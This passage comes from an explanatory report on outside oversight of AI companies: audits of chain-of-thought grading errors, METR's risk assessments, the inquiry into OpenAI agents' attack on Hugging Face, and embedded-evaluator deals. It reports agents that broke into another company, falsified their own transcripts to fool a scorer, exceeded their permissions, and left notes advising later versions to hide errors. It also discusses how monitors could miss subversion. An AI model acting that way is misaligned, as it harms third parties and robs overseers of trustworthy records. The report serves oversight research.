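1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%

provided that the person reading knows that a chain of thought should not be there. The earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so 100 random examples would have had at most about a 1% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would have taken roughly 30,000. Since that error was concentrated near the end of training, an auditor would do better to take extra samples from there. Redwood Research also proposes changing only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and scoring the episode again. If the score moves by more than its usual random variation, the reward function has seen the chain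 of thought.

OpenAI built an automatic detector, ran it on its own past training runs, and found similar errors. Such a detector can examine far more episodes than a person can, but it can't examine runs missing from the archive. To show that no run used the method, an auditor would also need a complete list of runs, preferably checked against records of what the company's chips were doing.

Outsiders may be unable to tell how much harm an error did, even when everyone agrees that it happened. OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading its models' reasoning had probably not made that reasoning less revealing. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts this, but gives an example of damage that OpenAI's tests could have missed. For one model, the faulty scoring covered 1.5% of training episodes. If the model mentioned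 a wish for power in 0.1% of those and scored worse each time, this would have affected only 0.0015% of its training. The model might still have learned to stop mentioning it, because the total amount of training is so large. That total is a commercial secret, so outsiders can't calculate how much training 0.0015% represents.

The same review describes three ways to treat such gaps. A reader can assume that missing facts favour the company, draw conclusions only from the evidence shown, or assume that the company chose its evidence to persuade. Redwood Research found OpenAI's case very reasonable under the first approach, a bit worse under the second and "absolutely not convincing" under the third. Similarly, METR's checklist is useful evidence if Anthropic answered honestly but worth very little otherwise.

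### One assessment of four companies

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of only reviewing one model at a time. This would make reviewers less likely to overlook a company's most capable model, which may be one that only its employees use.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the first attempt. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how employees used and monitored them, and how fast AI research was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which of their non-public information it could disclose. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March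 2026.

METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to find or shut down. It expected this to become easier for them within months. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company.

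METR ran its own tests and chose its own questions, rather than only reviewing somebody else's argument. Its *Progress Report* (2026) drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and reports of real incidents, some of which the companies had disclosed privately. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

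METR still relied partly on the companies' own statements. It thought that monitoring the agents' reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. The word "intentionally" matters because the training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI were accidental, so a company that had made such an error could truthfully say this. METR also tested how well models performed without written reasoning, and one of its researchers tried to get past Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

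The companies could not veto the public report, but each could leave the exercise before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell anyone. METR says it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't learn from the report which company has the weakest safeguards.

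### What a redaction statement covers

In a redaction statement, an independent reviewer who has read the removed material says how much it matters. Without one, readers can't tell whether a blacked-out sentence hides a harmless technical detail or the strongest evidence against the conclusion, and suspicious readers may assume the worst. Readers have much less reason to worry if the reviewer says the sentence would not change the assessment.

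Anthropic (2025) said it removed text from the 2025 sabotage report because the text might help someone misuse AI or was commercially sensitive. METR saw all the removed text and judged how much Anthropic had taken out, whether the stated reasons were true, whether the benefits of secrecy outweighed the harm to the public, and whether any of the removed text affected METR's disagreements with the report. It also confirmed that the public version marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could see which arguments were missing text.

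METR found that only one group of redactions was material to its assessment, those about the increase in effective computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in the public version what kind of information it had removed. This seems a good compromise, because readers learn what the argument depends on without learning the trade secret.

METR can also correct the reasons Anthropic gives for its cuts. Anthropic attributed four of the five cuts in the Opus 4.6 report to protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

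The *Frontier Risk Report* says of all four companies together that, except where noted, no further redacted information "was important to our conclusions". This assurance is narrow, because METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this judgment was subjective and that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report. Those details could have mattered to a reader with a different question, such as how often agents misbehave at a particular company.

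A report with no redactions can also leave out a lot of relevant evidence. The section on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, which Anthropic only summarised. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence private.

Reviewers can only describe omissions they know about. If a developer never mentions an internal memo, the reviewer can't say whether it matters, and an honest redaction statement will read the same as it would if the memo did not exist. The developer might have withheld the memo deliberately, or the employee who answered the reviewer's questions might never have heard of it.

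METR's checklist addresses this indirectly by asking the developer to confirm that it has shared all essential information. A developer that is deliberately hiding some would have to make a false statement. That may deter it, and the statement gives employees something specific to contradict, but the checklist doesn't help the reviewer find the memo. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the sabotage report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of violations of its safety policy related to sabotage. That answer also came from the company, and it doesn't cover employees who knew of a problem but did not report it.

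Readers don't get even this limited help when no outsider reviews a report. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 contains a redacted incident and, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), also discusses chains of thought exposed to grading. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to demand an outside audit of such reports but had not used it.

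## Six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

Investigators of an incident can try to establish what a model did, whereas reviewers of a risk report have to judge what it might do. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, hundreds of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, then spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. On 26 August they published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

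### The terms of the visit

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

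OpenAI also set the start and end dates. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face's account supports the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope.

Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI had replaced the affected system on 6 July, and said that doing so erased the messages agents had left there. The investigators saw one transcript from before the replacement, and OpenAI told them they were missing no critical steps. Replacing the system was a sensible repair, but outsiders could not recover the evidence that was lost.

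As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It estimated this was worth roughly $400,000, about what Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI supplied it. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They wrote part of their first draft on site, and OpenAI then sent it to their outside accounts.

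The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the visit, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the published version paraphrases some of the rest. The report opens with much the same redaction statement as METR's *Frontier Risk Report*.

Some of the redactions still prevent readers from checking a calculation. The investigators first calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after the agents found one another, then decided this was too high and lowered it to 3–4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons for the change, which is too small to affect any of the main findings.

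### How two days became six

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they reported gaps in the data.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | Better understood, but missing most of the activity |
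| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | Over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial extra time and decided to go ahead with the existing material.

During the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from a copy of the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then supplied a much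 fuller set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

Wijk and colleagues used the new set to trace 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably identified which agent wrote each of six more. If the set had included the agents behind only 95% of messages, they would have got a result at least that good about 4% of the time. Their claim to have the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity therefore seems sound.

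The comparison showed that a search had missed most of the relevant agents. OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts, so a dishonest developer in its position could have altered them to match. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, and when it repeated the test itself, it confirmed that its earlier data was inadequate.

If the visit had ended after two days as planned, the investigators would have had less than a third of the activity to work from. They would also have missed one of their most important findings, that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts, which they learned only on the third visit.

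### What the agents did and why

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found each other.

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it had not intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

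According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents believed that this scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Stealing the answers is a less likely motive, because within hours of setting up the board the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves.

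If this account of the motive is right, guarding the answers more closely would not have prevented the attack. The evidence for the account comes partly from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that drove them. But their behaviour also fits the account, since by 10 July most messages on the board were about ways to trick the scorer.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, based partly on the visit. The investigators did not see that account in advance or check its claims. Agreement between the two accounts therefore provides less independent confirmation than readers might think.

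### Records that the agents had altered

AI agents had tampered with the records before the investigators arrived. The agents had found ways to make a transcript show one command when the computer had run another. Auditors usually worry that the developer has falsified the records.

Wijk and colleagues report that 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained at least one false entry. This does not mean that 7% of the recorded activity was false. The false entries they found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the agent appeared to tell the computer to display the word "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

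The 7% is also probably too low, because it came from an automated search that missed several cases the investigators know of, including one by the agent that started the message board. If the search caught only half of the affected transcripts, the true figure would be about 15%. Estimates of how many agents were interested in tampering varied even more with the method, from at least 20% with a strict search to around 50% with looser ones.

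Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that the agents also made false entries that nobody noticed. They argue that tampering good enough to erase its own traces would be far more sophisticated than the crude tests they saw, and that agents capable of it would probably have left some half-successful attempts along the way. This is reasonable, though half-successful attempts would also be harder to spot than crude ones.

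The agents also tried to edit or delete older records, but the investigators found no case in which they succeeded. By 19 July, after the period under investigation, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board. OpenAI made its copy of the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed the board significantly, because every deletion attempt the investigators saw had failed and the agents had little reason to change it. They had no transcripts from those last days to confirm this.

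In the cases the investigators saw, agents that wrote about altering transcripts aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people. That is somewhat reassuring about their intentions, but a false entry meant for the scorer misleads a human investigator just as well.

Hugging Face's records helped with part of the problem because they came from another company. The investigators had no outside source for events inside OpenAI. The tamper-evident logs that Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-4 would help here, provided that the agents could not access the system that writes them.

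### AI agents as investigators

The transcripts were too long for three people to read. Many were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Even if each transcript were only one million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read all 1,300.

The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents often directed other agents. They searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, picked out notable passages, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but admit they did not have time to read all of it. OpenAI limited how fast the investigators could run the model, and had raised that limit tenfold by the third visit.

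Some of the errors were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice such mistakes and expect that others remain.

A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and said the first might have made it sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

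The second review added little, because the same model is likely to make the same misjudgement twice. A model from another company, or a person reading a random sample, would have been a better check. The investigators read some randomly chosen passages themselves, but their AI analysts had picked out most of what they read.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They worried that reading about agents that had colluded might make their own analysts more likely to collude.

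These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The message count is fairly reliable because the investigators used simple text searches, although AI agents wrote much of the code. The finding that about 700 agents joined the attack depends on the model's classifications, but attacking Hugging Face is a fairly clear category.

The finding that needs most caution is that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", as Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary published the next day under the same title. The search behind this relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to recognise deception, and the malicious code submission shows that the model could describe a deceptive act as if it were innocent. The finding may still be true, but a search that relied on a lenient model would tend to find little deception whether or not it was rare.

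Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say that they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI.

### What they could not ask

The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without guardrails.

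Without the main model, they could not repeat the events under different conditions. They concluded that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating, and the transcripts support this. A direct test would be to give the same model only solvable tasks and see whether it still cheated.

On 28 July, a day before the agreement, METR set out what an independent investigation should cover. The list included whether specific training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but said a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

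Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones on METR's list. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Those three questions may be the most useful to someone deciding whether OpenAI's next test is safe.

Related events also fell outside the dates under investigation. OpenAI said in a conference talk that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators were not asked to examine whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else.

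An OpenAI agent had also hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, according to the lawsuit described in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026). The August report did not mention this, although nothing in it was false.

### The argument over independence

Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Some argued that nobody in any other industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation could redact it and decide whether to invite the same people back. They wanted something closer to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and doesn't need an airline's approval to publish.

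Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI's comments also led them to make corrections and change the report's emphasis and tone. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't see what an earlier draft emphasised.

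They argue that the visit was worthwhile because it gave outsiders over a thousand unredacted transcripts while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. They found its researchers forthcoming and call the exercise an excellent precedent. One of them, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". On that view, it was worth accepting narrow terms to learn something quickly.

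The critics are right that OpenAI had control, but it used some of that control to provide more data, including data that exposed the weakness of its first selection. The published report is clear about its limits, and it is good evidence of what the agents did from 7 to 13 July. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its repairs will work, so the report is no evidence of either.

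### The California lawsuit

California sued OpenAI over its safeguards on 16 November 2026. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these claims.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Attorney General's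 office has used stronger language in public, calling them "at least 80 cyber incidents" in a statement quoted by The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

The count depends heavily on what qualifies as losing control. Four days earlier, several campaign groups had sued five AI companies, including OpenAI. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites reports that companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of attacks and similar events.

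OpenAI's own count could also be too low even if the company is honest. The state notes that OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. A company can't report incidents it hasn't noticed, and an investigator who relies on the company's list will miss them too.

OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Detrow and Myrow report that he denied the company had stonewalled, and said it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The Vanguard USA reports that he also pointed to an independent report the company had "commissioned and published". If he meant the METR and Redwood report, it does not address the main allegation, because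 OpenAI's safeguards were outside its scope.

The state had legal powers that METR lacked, but by its own account it got much less. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. METR had received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. If the allegation is accurate, OpenAI shared far more with researchers who had agreed to its terms than with a government that might penalise it.

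Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told Detrow and Myrow that the lawsuit could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over evidence. Myrow, who covers such lawsuits, added that they can make a company's inner workings visible to the public unless the two sides settle before trial.

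## Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies from autumn 2026

Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them a good account of one incident but little chance to see how the company works from week to week. Embedded evaluators, whom OpenAI calls "embedded assessors", are outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to host them, and both had announced agreements by mid-November, though OpenAI's terms were much narrower than its promise.

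### The promises of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his pledge on 12 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that it came in an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

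Employee-level access could mean many things, because an employee who trains models usually sees far more than one who sells them. METR offered a more useful definition in October. It said evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

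Executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were among the six who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September. The voluntary accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls" and says its November agreements support it. thezvi finds it plausible that those agreements satisfy the accord, but not that they satisfy Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right, since the accord's quoted clause sets no minimum for access, time or publication.

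### The agreements

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Many of the details were still undecided, so the announcement is better evidence of what Anthropic intended than of what Faculty received.

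A second arrangement at Anthropic followed in October, giving a six-person team from METR employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions to the company's decision.

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce evaluates AI models, and Goodfire builds tools for studying what happens inside them. Much of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Some of it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at tasks and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

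The table gives the terms as the parties announced them. For Faculty, it includes what Anthropic says embedded evaluators in general will be able to do.

| Evaluator and host | Question | Duration | Access | Staff to interview | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Are the models aligned, and do the safeguards hold up under attack? | Five-year investment plan | "Comparable to an employee's" | Evaluators speak directly to employees | Evaluators can report incidents and inform the public; no standard rules yet |
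| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Do models try to undermine the controls on them, and would OpenAI notice? | Four months | Agreed models and periods, with relevant code, training data, scores, written reasoning and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses; Apollo can suggest people | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | What misaligned behaviour occurs in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | First phase covers one run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Interviews are not in the announced list of access | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
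| Transluce at OpenAI | How good and how broad are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance | No public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What goes wrong inside models during training, and how can OpenAI fix it? | Ongoing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Goodfire works with OpenAI's own researchers | Mainly for OpenAI; Goodfire will also publish findings |

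Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the main readers of its findings are the researchers who build those models, so it gives little assurance to people who can't check the models themselves.

Anthropic says embedded evaluators can verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments. Thezvi points out that none of the four OpenAI agreements includes this check.

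Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read staff messages on Slack. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI replied to critics that the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. Her answer is reasonable if the evaluators already know which claims to check, but staff messages are most useful for finding things that nobody thought to ask about.

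### Apollo's four claims

The Apollo agreement is the most detailed of the four. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six wants to know whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the controls on either. If all six work full time for four months, they will spend about 500 person-days inside OpenAI, compared with 18 person-days for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

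They will assess four claims, and different evidence could refute each one.

Apollo could refute the claim that **"training did not incentivize subversion"** by finding tasks on which a model scored better when it hid an error or got around a check than when it worked honestly. It should be able to look for such tasks because it will receive reinforcement learning records that include the scores and, where available, the model's written reasoning. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. If Apollo found that attempts with such notes scored higher, that would count heavily against the claim.

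Apollo and OpenAI found another reason for suspicion in earlier joint work: as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. A model that has learned to please its grader could also learn to hide mistakes from it. But the first claim could be true even of a subversive model, because a model can carry a habit from one setting into another where nobody rewarded it.

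**"Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion."** Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. One convincing case of subversion would refute this claim, although OpenAI could argue that the scenario was artificial and the model took it for fiction. Finding no subversion is harder to interpret, because Apollo and OpenAI have shown that a model's awareness of being tested affects how it behaves. Apollo can send questions to checkpoints from midway through training, which may recognise fewer tests than the finished model.

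**"Models have not attempted subversion during internal use."** A single log entry could disprove this claim. In July, OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts and gained administrator access to one of the company's systems, so the claim would be hard to defend if it covered every OpenAI model at all times. Whether those events count depends on which models and dates the agreement covers, and on whether a test counts as internal use. Readers of Apollo's report will need those definitions to interpret its verdict.

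**"Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable."** A model would be evidence against this claim if it undermined a control while its written reasoning looked innocent, or if its reasoning revealed the subversion but OpenAI's monitors missed it. Apollo could test the monitors by getting a model to subvert controls and counting how often they catch it. As with the planted faults in auditing games, that rate might not apply to subversion that arises by itself.

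The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose models made 20 attempts at subversion during the agreed period, and a search of the records had the same independent chance *d* of spotting each. The chance of finding none is

(1 − *d*)^20

If *d* is 50%, the chance of finding none of 20 attempts is about one in a million, so an empty search would be very strong evidence that there were not 20 attempts. If *d* is 5%, the chance is about 36%, and an empty search would be very little evidence. Apollo plans to cover both claims and its test results in its second report, and to publish its findings on training separately.

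### What evaluators may learn from employees

Employees can tell an evaluator things that nobody wrote down, but Apollo needs permission to hear much of this. OpenAI chooses the list of staff that Apollo's team may interview. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list.

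Under another rule, Apollo cannot use information from conversations with employees in what it publishes unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An attestation is much like a representation in an audit.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. OpenAI could attest that this happened, and Apollo could then publish it. Apollo could also find a two-week gap in the monitoring records and publish that as its own finding. If there is no usable record and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can't report what the engineer said, but it can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

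The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer can be mistaken or repeat a rumour. It also discourages OpenAI from staying silent, because Apollo can disclose a refusal. But the reader may not be able to tell whether the refusal concerned office gossip or a serious failure. Asking for an attestation may also expose the engineer, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed. If only a few approved people knew about the monitor, OpenAI may be able to work out who mentioned it.

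### Three dismissals

Employees had a recent reason to be careful. Between Altman's pledge and the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators.

The ostensible reason, according to thezvi, was that the three had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. The researchers have focused on what OpenAI now offers evaluators. Korbak described Altman's September statement as "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like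 access, and nobody had a good answer.

Both accounts could be true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule, and OpenAI may also be giving evaluators less than Altman promised. Outsiders can't judge the first point without knowing what the researchers shared. The second is easier to judge, because an employee wouldn't normally need approval to speak to each colleague.

thezvi also warns of a chilling effect, whether or not the dismissals were justified. Evaluators would struggle to measure such an effect, because an employee who is afraid to speak looks much like one who has nothing to report.

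### What a longer stay can reveal

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. First, a model may do serious harm inside the company long before its release. Second, the risk can depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Third, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

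A longer stay helps most with checking whether a company follows its own procedures. Suppose a company's policy requires a monitor on every internal use of its models. On a two-day visit, an evaluator can read the policy and see the monitor working, but may miss lapses even if nobody lies. An evaluator who stays for months may see a team launch a new tool in a hurry and connect the monitor three weeks later.

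A longer stay also makes an evaluator more likely to be present when something goes wrong. If a company's monitor fails for one week a year, chosen at random, an evaluator who stays a week has about a 4% chance of overlapping with the failure. For a four-month stay, the chance is about 35%. The evaluator still has to notice the failure. The calculation also assumes that the company behaves the same way while the evaluator is there, but a company that wanted to cut corners could wait until the evaluator had left.

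Evaluators who can see several checkpoints can also follow a model as it changes. If a model is caught hiding errors in 2% of tasks midway through training and in none at the end, the earlier checkpoints and the training records can help them find out whether the developer removed the cause or the model learned to hide its errors better.

There is some evidence that outsiders on site find things insiders miss. In earlier on-site tests of monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, outsiders found weaknesses that the companies then addressed, although the outsiders had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

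More access also gives evaluators more to read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its time keeping up with documents and to leave some unread. He was commenting as an outsider, but he is probably right that there will be more documents than six people can read. The investigators at OpenAI in August had only one incident to study and still had to leave most of the reading to AI agents.

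The Apollo pilot's four months are also far short of the several years that Brundage and colleagues envisage for AAL-3. The pilot is closer in length to AAL-2, but it examines far less of the company than an audit at either level would.

### What METR proposed and what it got

Evaluators can easily miss a problem that arose in a training run they were not allowed to examine. METR's October proposal would have reduced this risk. It was for a broad survey of misalignment to establish the worst that a developer's AI agents could plausibly do. METR wanted access to training code and the company's simulation tools. It also wanted to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example.

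Under the November agreement, METR will assess one run, OpenAI's largest frontier reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample from the run's checkpoints and from the records of training, tests and monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

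Within the chosen run, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI has asked it to look for failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. If OpenAI can give METR only one run, the largest is a sensible choice, because it is likely to shape the company's most capable models. Choosing the largest also makes it harder for OpenAI to steer METR towards a run it knows to be free of problems, although METR would need records of the other runs to confirm that this one is the largest.

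The size of a run is a poor guide to where misbehaviour will first appear. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on a research model that was not meant for release. METR could examine all of the selected run and correctly report that it found nothing alarming, yet have no evidence about a smaller experiment elsewhere in the company. OpenAI might not realise that the experiment was important, or might prefer that nobody looked at it.

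Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, called METR's scope "extremely narrow", but thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step towards better ones. OpenAI spokeswoman Gaby Raila told Boise State Public Radio that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time".

### Control of publication

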